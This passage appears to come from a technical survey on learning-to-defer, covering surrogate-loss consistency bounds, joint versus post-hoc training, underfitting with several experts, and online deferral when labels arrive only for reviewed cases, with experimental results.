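Here h stands for all K + 1 scores, and L*(H) is the lowest system loss in the class. The minimizability gaps, M_L(H) and M_S(H), are each the difference between the loss of the best single model in H and the average loss when the best model in H is chosen separately for each input. The theorem requires all the scores to come from the same family of functions and to be able to take any value at any input, which holds for linear models and common neural networks.

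Apart from the gaps, a model with close to the lowest surrogate loss in its class also has close to the lowest system loss in its class. The gaps are 0 for the class of all functions. In that class, a model within 0.02 of the lowest surrogate loss is within 0.2 of the lowest system loss, and guaranteeing a system loss within 0.01 of the lowest requires a surrogate loss within 0.00005 of its minimum. The bound has to cover the worst distribution, so most models will do better.

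In a limited class, M_S(H) can stay positive however much data there is. If it is 0.02, even a model that reaches the lowest surrogate loss in its class is only guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the lowest system loss. The Mozannar–Sontag loss can have an H-consistency bound without being realizable-consistent because its gap can be positive even when the class contains a perfect pair. In ordinary classification, the corresponding gap is zero in that case.

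With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the right-hand side becomes (K + 1)·(S(h) − S*(H) + M_S(H)) for any deferral cost between 0 and 1. For ten classes and no gaps, a surrogate loss within 0.001 of its minimum guarantees a system loss within 0.011 of its minimum, compared with 0.045 from the square-root bound. For 1,000 classes, the same surrogate loss gives a bound of 1.001, which is uninformative because the system loss is never more than 1.

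The loss with the better bound may be harder to minimise. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of it for several experts. Let s be the total share the model gives to the options that would be correct on an example. The gradients that raise those options' scores sum to s(1 − s), which is only about 0.01 when s is 1%. With a logarithmic loss on s, they would sum to 0.99. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, the classifier trained with this loss was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Mao, Mohri and Zhong successfully trained models with Ψ(t) = 1 − t and a single expert, so this failure is not inevitable, but no consistency theorem predicts whether it will happen.

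### Joint or two-stage training

The alternative to joint training is to train the classifier first and then fit a deferral rule to it. This takes less compute if the classifier is a large pre-trained model, and the first stage needs only true labels. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) prove that the system's excess loss is at most the classifier's excess error rate plus a term that shrinks to 0 as the deferral rule approaches the minimum of its own surrogate. Two-stage training is therefore also consistent. However, the classifier's excess error rate is measured against the best of all functions, so the bound may be large for a simple classifier.

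How the two approaches compare depends partly on how much data there is. For binary classification, Mozannar and Sontag bound the excess system loss of the classifier and deferral rule that together do best on n training examples. One term of the bound measures how hard the deferral rule is to learn from n·P(m ≠ y)/2 examples, where P(m ≠ y) is the expert's error rate. If the expert is right 95% of the time, 10,000 training examples give only 250 for this term, because an accurate expert makes few mistakes to learn from.

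Answers from experts are also more expensive than ordinary labels. Mozannar and Sontag tested training with few expert answers using CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crdowdworker answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated a typical annotator by drawing one of these answers at random, which gave an expert who was right on 95.2% of all images and 91.0% of cat images. The training data had expert answers for 5,000 images and only true labels for another 50,000. For the joint method, they first trained a model to predict the expert's mistakes and used it to fill in the missing answers.

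The joint system was 96.3% accurate and the two-stage system 95.1%, about the same as the expert alone. But the joint system deferred 48% of cases and the two-stage system only 21%. With a fee of 0.05 per deferral, the average loss per case would be 0.061 for the joint system and 0.059 for the two-stage system, so the two-stage system would be slightly better. In 2022, Charusaie, Mozannar, Sontag and Samadi addressed the shortage of expert answers with active learning, in which the system chooses the cases that the expert labels.

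Mozannar and Sontag's other experiments used experts whose mistakes they had designed. On CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 chest X-rays, the task was to detect five conditions. The simulated radiologist was always right if the X-ray showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise, to imitate a doctor who knows some patients' histories. They compared systems by AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. At its best coverage, the joint system scored roughly 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the two-stage system, depending on the condition. When the radiologist was right 70% of the time on both kinds of X-ray, the difference was 0.01 or less. The joint method used ordinary training for its first three rounds and the deferral loss only for a fourth.

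The task in the hate speech experiment was to classify 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated expert was right on 75% of tweets that a language model identified as African-American English and on 90% of the others. Joint training and two-stage training had similar accuracy, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

The experiment also measured how much more often a system wrongly flags tweets in African-American English than other tweets. With an expert who was 90% accurate on both kinds of tweet, this difference in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the two-stage system that combined them. The joint system was not significantly better on this measure. Both methods are designed to minimize average loss, not to reduce this difference.

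Mozannar and colleagues later compared the methods on data with real human answers:

| Data | Expert | Confidence threshold | Two-stage | Mozannar–Sontag loss | One-versus-all | 2023 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, expert knows 5 classes | simulated | 74.7% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10H | human | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | human | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
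| X-rays, pneumothorax | human | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | human | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

The best and worst of these methods are 17 points apart with the simulated expert, but at most 1.5 points apart with human experts. On hate speech, the best method is a threshold on the classifier's confidence, which ignores the expert. The differences are larger on a set of 1,200 images with added noise. At the highest noise level, the Mozannar–Sontag loss gives 70.7% and the confidence threshold 75.6%. Large gains from joint training thus come mostly from experts whose mistakes follow a pattern that researchers designed.

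The 2023 loss in the table includes an extra cross-entropy term that trains the classifier on all examples, with a weight chosen on validation data. With this term, the loss is no longer realizable consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong tested losses that have both guarantees on the hate speech and CIFAR-10H data. Across six losses, average accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech and from 96.3% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10H, with standard deviations of up to 0.6 points over three runs. These results don't show that either guarantee improves accuracy on such data.

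Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the two-stage confidence comparison first. Joint training is most worthwhile when the model must be small and the expert is much better on some kinds of cases than others.

### Underfitting when deferral has a fee

Joint training can also make the classifier worse when there is a fee f. In the cost-weighted loss, an example on which the expert is wrong has weight 1 + f on the true label and f on every other label. With 100 classes and a fee of 0.05, the wrong labels have a total weight of 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, compared with 1.05 for the true label.

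Suppose that at some x the true label is certain and the expert is always wrong. At the surrogate's minimum, the true label then has a share of

(1 + f) / (1 + K·f)

With a fee of 0.05, the true label's share is 0.70 for ten classes, 0.175 for 100 classes and 0.02 for 1,000. With 100 classes, each wrong label has a share of 0.0083, so the true label still has the largest share at the minimum and the loss is consistent. But the gap between the true label and each wrong one has shrunk from 1 to 0.17, and a network trained on a finite sample can easily rank a wrong label first. Narasimhan and colleagues identify this as label smoothing, a technique that gives wrong labels a little weight so that a model doesn't become overconfident. Here the amount of smoothing depends on the fee and the number of classes, and is not chosen for its effect on training.

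The smoothing is heaviest where the expert is least accurate, which is also where the classifier matters most. If the expert is right 90% of the time at some x, the average weight on the wrong labels falls from 4.95 to 0.495.

Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100, with a larger network as the expert and fees from 0 to 1. As the fee rose, the small network underfitted: its accuracy fell substantially even on its training images. Their version of the loss smooths every example, while the original smooths only those the expert gets wrong, so the experiment probably overstates the problem for the original. The one-versus-all loss has the same problem when extended to include a fee.

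Their remedy is to keep the fee out of the classifier's training and bring it in afterwards, which they call post-hoc deferral. One method trains a model with no fee to estimate the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy, and then applies the optimal rule e(x) − f > q(x) to the estimates. A hospital that changes its fee needs only to change f in this rule. The excess system loss is at most

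(1 + f)·E[ Σ_k |p̂_k(x) − p_k(x)| ] + 2·E[ |ê(x) − e(x)| ]

where the hats mark estimates. If the errors in the class probabilities add up to 0.04 on average and the estimate of the expert's accuracy is off by 0.03, then with a fee of 0.05 the system is within about 0.10 of the optimum.

The other method freezes the classifier and trains only a deferral score r(x), with the loss

1{h(x) ≠ y}·φ(r(x)) + (f + 1{m ≠ y})·φ(−r(x))

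where φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss, and the system defers when r(x) is positive. At the minimum, the score corresponds to the cost of keeping the case divided by the combined cost of keeping and deferring it, and the system defers when this ratio is above ½. With the fee of 0.05, the ratio is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for type A, 0.30/0.43 = 0.70 for type B and 0.45/1.00 = 0.45 for type C, so the system defers only type B.

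Without a fee, the second method becomes ordinary classification with two labels. If the model and the expert are both right or both wrong on an example, deferring does not change the loss. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* therefore keeps only the training examples where exactly one of them is right. If these are 15% of the examples, the other 85% contribute nothing to the deferral rule.

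Narasimhan and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The experts were neural networks trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. Both post-hoc methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when a high fee kept deferrals rare. At such fees, the jointly trained systems were less accurate than the small network trained normally and used alone. When the expert was a larger network trained on all the classes, a simple confidence threshold was almost as good as the post-hoc methods.

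Post-hoc deferral cannot fix a poor classifier. In a simulation with a linear classifier, the method that uses estimated probabilities did worse than the one that trains a deferral score, because a linear model could not estimate the probabilities well.

### Underfitting with several experts

Underfitting can occur even without a fee when there are several experts. For J experts, the multi-expert version of the Mozannar–Sontag loss gives label k an optimal share of p_k/(1 + e₁ + … + e_J). If there are 20 experts and each is right 85% of the time, a label that is certain gets a share of 1/18, or 0.056. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can therefore make the trained system worse, although the best possible rule can only improve.

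In an ImageNet test with simulated experts on different dog breeds, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20. With the one-versus-all loss, it rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. That loss has no shared denominator, so small shares can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that each new expert adds a term to the loss, while the classifier still has only one.

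Their own method keeps the term for the true label but only one expert term, for the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on the example. The denominator is then 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. On ImageNet, the method's error rate stayed between 41% and 43% regardless of the number of experts. On two image datasets with real human experts, going from two experts to eight raised the error of the older softmax loss from 15.2% to 16.7% on the first and from 1.3% to 3.4% on the second. With the new method, the error fell from 15.2% to 13.4% on the first and rose from 1.2% to 2.0% on the second.

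Liu and colleagues prove that the new method is consistent if, for any group of experts, adding the best expert raises the chance that at least one is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Montreuil and colleagues found that when two experts are both right, training with this method raises the score of whichever is already ahead and lowers the other's, so an early lead can become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the system almost never chose the specialist on cases that other experts could also handle.

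### Estimating the expert's accuracy

To choose between keeping and deferring without a fee, one only has to know which score is higher. To apply a new fee or tell a clinic how reliable its radiologist is on a kind of scan, one needs e(x) itself. At the minimum of the Mozannar–Sontag loss, the share for deferring is s = e/(1 + e), and therefore

e = s / (1 − s)

The expert's probability of being right, e, cannot exceed 1, so deferral's share of the softmax, s, should never exceed ½. But the softmax does not enforce this limit. A trained network can give deferral a share of 0.55, which implies that the expert is right with probability 1.22. Verma and Nalisnick identified this problem in 2022.

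Estimates below 1 can be unreliable too, because the formula magnifies small errors. Shares of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.49 correspond to expert accuracies of 0.89, 0.92 and 0.96, so a one-point error in the share becomes an error of nearly four points in the accuracy. The class probabilities don't have this problem, because dividing each label's share by 1 − s always gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

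*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extends both the softmax and the one-versus-all loss to several experts. With the softmax, each expert's estimated accuracy is the probability assigned to that expert divided by the total probability assigned to the labels. For ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, the labels should get 0.10 in total and each expert 0.09. If a trained network instead gives the labels 0.09 and each expert 0.091, the estimated accuracy is 1.01, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

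The one-versus-all loss avoids impossible values because the deferral output is a separate estimate between 0 and 1, but that estimate isn't necessarily calibrated. An output of 0.9 is calibrated only if the expert is right on 90% of the cases that receive it, which one has to check on held-out data. The label outputs are also separate, so before training has converged, a model may give two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and it is then unclear which to compare with a deferral output of 0.75. Narasimhan and colleagues found that the class probabilities may be poor when there are many labels.

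In 2023 Cao, Mozannar and several co-authors argued that the softmax itself is not at fault. The trouble, in their view, comes from treating deferral exactly like a label. Their asymmetric softmax, as Montreuil and colleagues describe it, takes the class probabilities from the label scores alone. Let R be the sum of exp(g_k) over all labels except the one with the highest score. The estimated accuracy of the expert is

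exp(g_{K+1}) / ( exp(g_{K+1}) + R )

This estimate always lies between 0 and 1. The top label's probability has the same form and the same R, with that label's score in place of g_{K+1}, so comparing the two estimates gives the same decision as comparing the scores. For example, if exp(g) is 6 for the top label and 8 for deferring, and R is 2, the model's estimated accuracy is 0.75 and the expert's is 0.80, so the system defers. At the minimum of the loss, the estimates equal q(x) and e(x).

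The estimate for the expert still depends on the label scores through R, so errors in it change how the classifier trains. Montreuil and colleagues show that this effect can grow with the number of experts. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts whose abilities overlapped, the classifier's accuracy under the asymmetric softmax fell from 83.1% with eight experts to 68.0% with 32. This is a serious problem when there are many experts, but it doesn't undermine the method for a single expert.

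### Separating the outputs

The decoupled surrogate, which Montreuil and colleagues proposed in April 2026, uses a softmax over the labels to estimate the class probabilities p_k and a separate yes-or-no output u_j for each expert's accuracy. The loss on one example is

−log p_y − (λ/J)·Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y}·log u_j + 1{m_j ≠ y}·log(1 − u_j) ]

where λ sets the total weight of the experts. The system defers to the expert with the highest u_j if it exceeds the largest p_k. Since all the outputs are probabilities, an operator can subtract each expert's fee from u_j before making the comparison. With one expert and λ = 1, this is the hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used in 2022 to get estimates for post-hoc deferral. The new elements are the extension to many experts, the averaging over them and the analysis.

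During training, each correct expert's score rises regardless of what the other experts answered, and the label scores change only in response to the true label. If one network produces all the outputs, its earlier layers must still support scoring both the labels and the experts.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that the excess system loss is at most

max( 2√2, √(2J/λ) ) · √(excess surrogate loss)

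As experts are added, the first factor stays at 2.83 only if λ grows in proportion to J. With λ = 1 and 32 experts, the factor is 8.

In their CIFAR-10 test with simulated experts, the decoupled system was about 92% accurate with 8, 16 or 32 experts, compared with 91% for an ordinary classifier that never defers. It was the only deferral method tested that beat that classifier at every number of experts. Liu and colleagues' method stayed at about 86%. The CIFAR-10H test used real annotators and a pre-trained network in which only the last part was trained. The decoupled system was the most accurate in that test with 5, 10 and 20 annotators.

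The gains were small even with the decoupled loss. A third test, on forest cover data, used five other models as experts. Choosing the right model for every case would have been 9.8 points more accurate than always using the best single model. The decoupled system was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary classifier, but its own classifier was 94.1% accurate. If those figures cover the same cases, the system would have been more accurate without deferring.

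## When labels arrive only for deferred cases

A running system may get a true label only when it defers, and those labels then train its next version. This breaks the first two premises of the consistency proofs, that the training set doesn't depend on the deferral rule and that every example has a true label. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts a month per reviewer, so people can label only a tiny share.

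Suppose a later test reveals the true label of each deferred case after the expert has answered, so the system records a complete triple (x, y, m) for that case. Suppose also that it gets no labels for the cases it keeps. How much a learner can do with this data depends on how the system chose which cases to defer.

### Weighting the labels that arrive

Let π(x) be the chance that a case with input x is reviewed. Training only on reviewed cases weights the average loss at each x by π(x). With an unrestricted model class, this weighting does no harm given enough data, as long as π(x) is never 0 and the choice of which cases to review depends only on x. Such a class can minimise the surrogate loss separately at each x, and multiplying the average loss there by π(x) doesn't change where its minimum lies. With the Mozannar–Sontag loss, the best share for deferring is still e/(1 + e).

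When no classifier in a limited class gets every input right, the best one depends on how common each input is. In the earlier problem, the four kinds of case, x = 1 to 4, make up 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the total and have the labels negative, positive, negative and positive. The best classifier with a single cut-off predicts "positive" above 3.5 and is wrong on 20% of cases. If reviewers see every case at x = 1 and x = 2 but only a tenth of those at x = 3 and x = 4, the cut-off at 3.5 is wrong on 43% of the reviewed cases and a cut-off at 1.5 on only 7%. Training therefore picks 1.5, which is wrong on 30% of all cases.

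Inverse-probability weighting corrects the proportions by multiplying the loss on each reviewed case by 1/π(x). A reviewed case at x = 3 then counts ten times, because it also stands for nine that nobody reviewed. Let Z be 1 if a case gets a review and 0 otherwise. For a surrogate loss ℓ,

E[ (Z/π(x)) · ℓ(x, y, m) | x ] = (1/π(x)) · P(Z = 1 | x) · E[ ℓ(x, y, m) | x ] = E[ ℓ(x, y, m) | x ]

The first step holds if, among cases with the same x, the choice of cases for review does not depend on the label or the expert's answer. The second holds if π(x) is positive and known. Averaging over x then gives the surrogate's expectation over all cases, so the consistency theorems apply again. The system should record the chance of review at each decision, because every new version of the rule changes that chance.

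A threshold rule alone doesn't meet the condition, because it reviews every case on one side of the threshold and none on the other. So an operator has to send the expert some randomly chosen cases that the rule would keep. In the three-type example, the best rule defers only type B. Reviewing a type A or type C case adds 0.10 to the loss from keeping it, so reviewing 5% of them raises the average loss from 0.130 to about 0.134.

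The larger drawback is higher variance. Suppose an operator wants to estimate the model's error rate on 10,000 type A cases, where the true rate is 5%. With a label for every case, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 percentage points. With labels for only a random 5% of cases, each weighted by twenty, it rises to 1.0 point.

A learner can also concentrate its reviews on the examples that best help it choose between deferral rules. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related problem, in which the learner knows every true label but pays for each expert's answer. For each training example, the method picks an expert with probability q, requests that expert's answer with probability p, and weights the result by 1/(qp). It keeps a list of candidate deferral rules that have done nearly as well as the best so far, and sets p to the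 largest difference between any two of these rules in the loss term for that expert.

Where all the remaining candidates agree, p is 0, which does no harm because the missing answer couldn't change which candidate is best. This exception doesn't apply to an unrestricted class, which always contains functions that disagree.

In DeSalvo and colleagues' experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. With four equally likely experts, 1,000 candidate rules and a million examples, it bounds the excess surrogate loss at 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. The main version of the method starts from a finished classifier and trains only the deferral rule, while a second version trains both.

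### Inputs that nobody reviews

Suppose nobody reviews type A cases. In one world the model is right on 95% of them, and in another on 75%. The expert is right on 90% in both worlds, and consulting the expert adds 0.05 to the loss, so deferring type A cases has an average loss of 0.15. Keeping them has an average loss of 0.05 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, so the best rule keeps them in the first world and defers them in the second.

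A learner sees the same data in both worlds, type A inputs without labels, so it has to make the same decision in both. Either decision adds an avoidable loss of 0.10 per case in one of the worlds, and tossing a coin adds 0.05 on average in both. A consistent loss would have to lead to the best rule in each world. With an unrestricted model class, no loss can do that, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. An older dataset with labels for type A would show which world the learner is in, but only if type A cases haven't changed since it was collected.

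Reviewing too few cases causes a milder form of the same trouble. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study a learner that gets a label only when it abstains. Suppose that at some input the available answer is always right in one world and wrong with probability ε in the other. A learner that makes an average of a unnecessary abstentions in the first world then makes, on average, at least

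ε · ( e^(−2εa) · T − a )

mistakes over T cases in the second. With a million cases and 100 unnecessary abstentions, setting ε to 0.005 gives about 1,840 mistakes. In general, the product of the two numbers has to grow at least in proportion to T, so a learner can reduce one only by increasing the other.

### What a limited class can settle

Gangrade and colleagues also give a method that matches this trade-off in its dependence on T. It chooses among N candidates, each of which sets both when to answer and what to answer, so the classifier and the deferral rule are learned together. The method discards a candidate once a label shows that it made a mistake. If the remaining candidates all respond in the same way, the method follows them. Otherwise, it abstains with probability p and gives one of their answers the rest of the time. A faulty candidate then makes around 1/p mistakes before a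 random abstention exposes it, so the N candidates make at most about N/p mistakes in total. The random abstentions number at most about pT. With p = √(N/T), both totals are of order √(NT), apart from a logarithmic factor.

The comparison here is with the candidate that abstains least often among those that never make a mistake. This standard is so strict that, in the two-world example, it requires abstaining on an input where the model is right 99.5% of the time. Chow's rule would abstain there only if the reject cost were below 0.005. All 600 candidates in the paper's experiments made at least one mistake, so the researchers had to relax the rule for discarding candidates.

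Assumptions about the shape of the classes can replace some labels. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that starts with no data. For each query, it either asks an expert, who is always right, or guesses without finding out whether the guess was correct. Queries are points in a d-dimensional space, and the points with a given label form a convex region, which means any point between two members also belongs to it. If the expert has labelled the points 0.2 and 0.6 on a line as "billing", the point 0.4 must be "billing" too. The method asks the expert only when a query lies outside the regions it can fill in this way, so the deferral rule follows from what the classifier has learned.

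If the assumption holds, this method never makes a mistake, and the total cost of its expert calls grows no faster than (log T)^d. When T is a million queries, the bound, ignoring constants, is about 14 in one dimension, 190 in two and 500,000 in five. It is useless for language models' representations of text, which have hundreds of dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues propose variants that guess more readily. The queries also have to arrive at random. An adversary who always asks about the midpoint of the interval where a boundary may lie forces the learner to call the expert or risk an error nearly every time. If the regions aren't convex, the method makes mistakes that it never discovers, because it gets no labels inside the regions it has filled in.

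### Reviews that depend on hidden information

So far the choice of cases for review has depended only on x and chance. Suppose instead that a nurse, who can see the patients, decides which X-rays go to a radiologist. Half the patients with a certain kind of X-ray look ill, and the model calls all patients with that kind of X-ray healthy. It is correct for 60% of those who look ill and 90% of the others, so its accuracy q(x) is 0.75. The nurse sends 80% of the patients who look ill and 20% of the others for review. Patients who look ill then make up four fifths of the reviewed group, and the model is correct for only 66% of that group.

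Weighting by the chance of review given x doesn't help. Half of the patients with this X-ray get a review, so every label has the same weight of 2, and the estimate stays at 0.66 however many patients there are. An unrestricted model class doesn't help either, because the sample is unrepresentative even among patients with the same x. If the loss from deferring is 0.30, the system will defer all of these patients, although the loss from keeping them is only 0.25. Something similar happens when customers ask a chatbot for a human because they have noticed its answer is wrong.

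If the nurse records how each patient looks, the weights become 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, and the estimate returns to 0.75. The model doesn't need a new patient's appearance as an input, because appearance is used only to compute the weights. Without the record, the labels only narrow q(x) to between 0.33 and 0.83, since the model could be right about all the unreviewed half or wrong about all of it. The other solution is to review a random sample of patients, whatever the nurse thinks.

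### The self-confirming error

Random reviews cost money, so an operator may want to stop reviewing a kind of case once the model seems to handle it well. Suppose the expert is always right, each deferral has a loss of 0.25, and each error has a loss of 1. The system should then defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 0.75. If the accuracy on one kind of case is 0.60, the model still has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, of answering the first four cases correctly. A learner that relies on the average would then estimate the accuracy at 1 and stop deferring these cases. It would get no more labels to correct the estimate, and its average loss from then on would be 0.40 per case instead of 0.25.

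Later reviews can end in the same way. If three of the first four answers are correct and the fifth is too, the average is 0.80 and the reviews stop. By the fifth case, there is already a 34% chance that the learner has made the error.

The learner can correct an underestimate of the model's accuracy. If the accuracy is 0.90 but two of the first four answers are wrong, the learner keeps deferring, gets more labels and eventually finds out that the model is good enough. A learner that sees labels only for deferred cases should therefore be pessimistic about the model until it has enough evidence.

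### Deferring to a queue

Saketos and colleagues apply this kind of pessimism to their system, whose deferral rule uses only the language model's confidence, which takes one of K levels, and the length of the experts' queue. At most one query arrives in each round. The language model is fixed, so learning changes only the deferral rule. The loss is c_e for a wrong answer, c_exp for a deferral, and c_hold per round for each query in the queue.

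Let M_t(b) be the full price of a deferral, which is the review cost plus the expected increase in all later costs from adding one query to a queue of length b in round t. If the model's accuracy at confidence level j is h_j, the best rule defers when

h_j < 1 − M_t(b)/c_e

This is the rule e(x) − f > q(x) with an infallible expert and a fee that depends on the queue. The threshold falls as the queue grows. In the last round, if the experts finish one query per round with probability μ, the fee works out as

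M_T(b) = c_exp + c_hold · (b + 1 − μ)/μ

In the paper's main experiments, c_e is 1, c_exp is 0.25, c_hold is 0.03 and μ is 0.35. The last-round threshold is 0.69 for an empty queue, 0.35 with four queries waiting and 0.09 with seven. So a query on which the model is 60% accurate should go to the expert if the queue is empty, but not if four others are waiting. The threshold never exceeds 0.69 in earlier rounds.

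The moving threshold also helps with learning. Cases at a confidence level that the rule defers only when the queue is short still get labeled from time to time. These labeled cases are a fair sample of that level because, in this model, the length of the queue is independent of whether the next answer is right.

The algorithm, called KL-PBD, replaces each unknown accuracy with a lower confidence bound. If N labels have arrived for a level and the model was right on a share ĥ of them, the bound is the smallest accuracy h for which

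N · kl(ĥ, h) ≤ log T + log log T

where kl(a, h) = a·log(a/h) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − h)) measures how poorly an accuracy of h explains an observed share a. Before any labels arrive, the bound is 0. The algorithm then applies the best rule as if the bounds were the true accuracies.

For T = 100,000, the right-hand side is about 14. After four correct answers out of four, the bound is only 0.03, so the system continues to defer. Even if every answer is correct, the bound doesn't exceed 0.75 until the 49th label. When the accuracy is 0.60, the probability of 49 correct answers in a row is about 1 in 74 billion.

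Pessimism increases the loss at levels where the model is good enough. Ignoring the queue and with the threshold still at 0.75, the bound passes the threshold after about 190 labels when accuracy is 0.90. Each label adds 0.15 more loss than keeping the case, for a total of 29. When accuracy is 0.80, the bound takes about 2,000 labels at an extra 0.05 each, for a total of 100. Levels close to the threshold therefore add more loss in total, although each unnecessary review adds less.

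### Regret with and without a gap

Regret here is the expected cost beyond that of the best rule for someone who knows the accuracies and faces the same queue. Let g be the smallest distance between any level's accuracy and any threshold that the best rule may use, excluding exact ties, where both decisions cost the same. Saketos and colleagues prove that the regret of KL-PBD is at most of order K·log T / g. The calculation above shows a similar dependence on the gap, with the cost rising from 29 to 100 when the gap was cut from 0.15 to 0.05.

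Without a minimum gap, the regret is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. If each level accounts for T/K queries and lies a distance g from the threshold, deciding wrongly every time adds g·T/K regret per level, while learning the right decision adds about 1/g. The worst case is g = √(K/T), where both equal √(T/K), so the K levels together add √(KT). With 21 levels and 100,000 queries, √(KT) is about 1,450, or 0.015 per query.

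The queue complicates the proof in two ways. First, labels arrive late, but the number of missing labels never exceeds the queue's limited capacity, so the delay adds little. Second, pessimism makes a place in the queue seem more valuable than it is, because if the model looks bad at every level, more future queries seem to need the expert. KL-PBD can therefore keep a query that it should defer, and the proof has to show that the total effect of these mistakes is also small.

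No algorithm can do much better. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the accuracies are, must have a regret of at least about

c_e · log T · Σ_j (h_j − τ)/kl(h_j, τ)

for large T, where τ is the long-run threshold for an empty queue and the sum covers only the levels with accuracy above τ. Levels below τ don't appear because the best rule defers them too when the queue is empty, so their labels cost nothing extra. Saketos and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(KT) for the worst case. If the experts clear every query before the next one arrives, KL-PBD matches the first bound exactly for large T.

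These results measure only the extra loss from having to learn the accuracies. If the confidence levels are uninformative, even a learner with zero regret can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Experiments with the queue

The experiments use real answers from small Qwen language models but simulate the queue and the infallible experts. The model's confidence is the share of its 20 answers to a question that agree. The questions come from two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and from MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Confidence is a poor guide to correctness on MedMCQA. Even when all 20 answers from the 4-billion-parameter model agree, they are right only 79% of the time.

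The table gives the average regret after 100,000 queries. The variant KL-PBD+ uses a less cautious bound, and the greedy version uses the average of the labels. The last column shows the regret of a rule that learns nothing and treats the confidence as the accuracy.

| Questions | Model | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Trusting the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
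| NuminaMath | Qwen3-4B | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-0.6B | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

KL-PBD always has lower regret than the greedy version, but in two of the six cases it has higher regret than trusting the confidence. If the confidence is roughly right to begin with, KL-PBD's caution adds more regret than it prevents over this many queries. KL-PBD+ has the lowest regret in all six cases, although the theorems are about the original algorithm.

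The greedy version's regret varied enormously between runs, which its averages don't show. On NuminaMath with a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs. Runs that deferred least had the highest regret, as one would expect if early luck had ended the reviews. The correlation between regret and deferral rate was between −0.85 and −0.95 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The greedy version's regret also grew about tenfold when the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 100,000, so the average run was not correcting its error with more queries. Regret for KL-PBD and KL-PBD+ grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4.

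Ignoring the queue can be even worse. In a test on MedMCQA with 50,000 queries, a cautious learner that ignored the queue had a regret of 10,060 when the experts finished a query in one round out of five, compared with 66 for KL-PBD. When the experts finished every query immediately, the cautious learner's regret was 158 and KL-PBD's was 113.

### When the classifier learns from the same labels

Being pessimistic about the model amounts to being optimistic about the value of a review. This approach is enough for Saketos and colleagues, whose language model is fixed, but Lykouris and Weng show that it can fail when the classifier also learns from the reviews. Lykouris and Weng's system decides whether to leave a post up or remove it, whether to queue it for review, and which post the reviewers see next. It has access only to each post's type, while the reviewers always find out how harmful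 the post is.

If the system knows the average harm of each type, it can calculate how much loss a review would prevent over a post's lifetime. The paper's rule queues a post if this amount, multiplied by a constant, is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Reviewers take the next post from the longest queue, after adjusting each queue's length for how quickly they can review that type. If the system doesn't know the averages, the obvious extension is to use optimistic estimates of the preventable loss.

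Lykouris and Weng construct an example with texts and videos in which this extension fails. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Texts stay up 96 times as long, so reviewing a text prevents far more loss than reviewing a video. The queue of texts is always longer, and with probability at least 1 − 2/T the reviewers never see a video. The system therefore has no data on videos and leaves them all up, although removing them all would be wrong only 5% of the time.

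Giving priority to texts would be correct if the system already knew that most videos are harmful. Reviewing a particular video does little good in that case, but its label would help the classifier handle all the later videos that nobody reviews. Even an optimistic estimate of a review's value for the present case leaves out this benefit.

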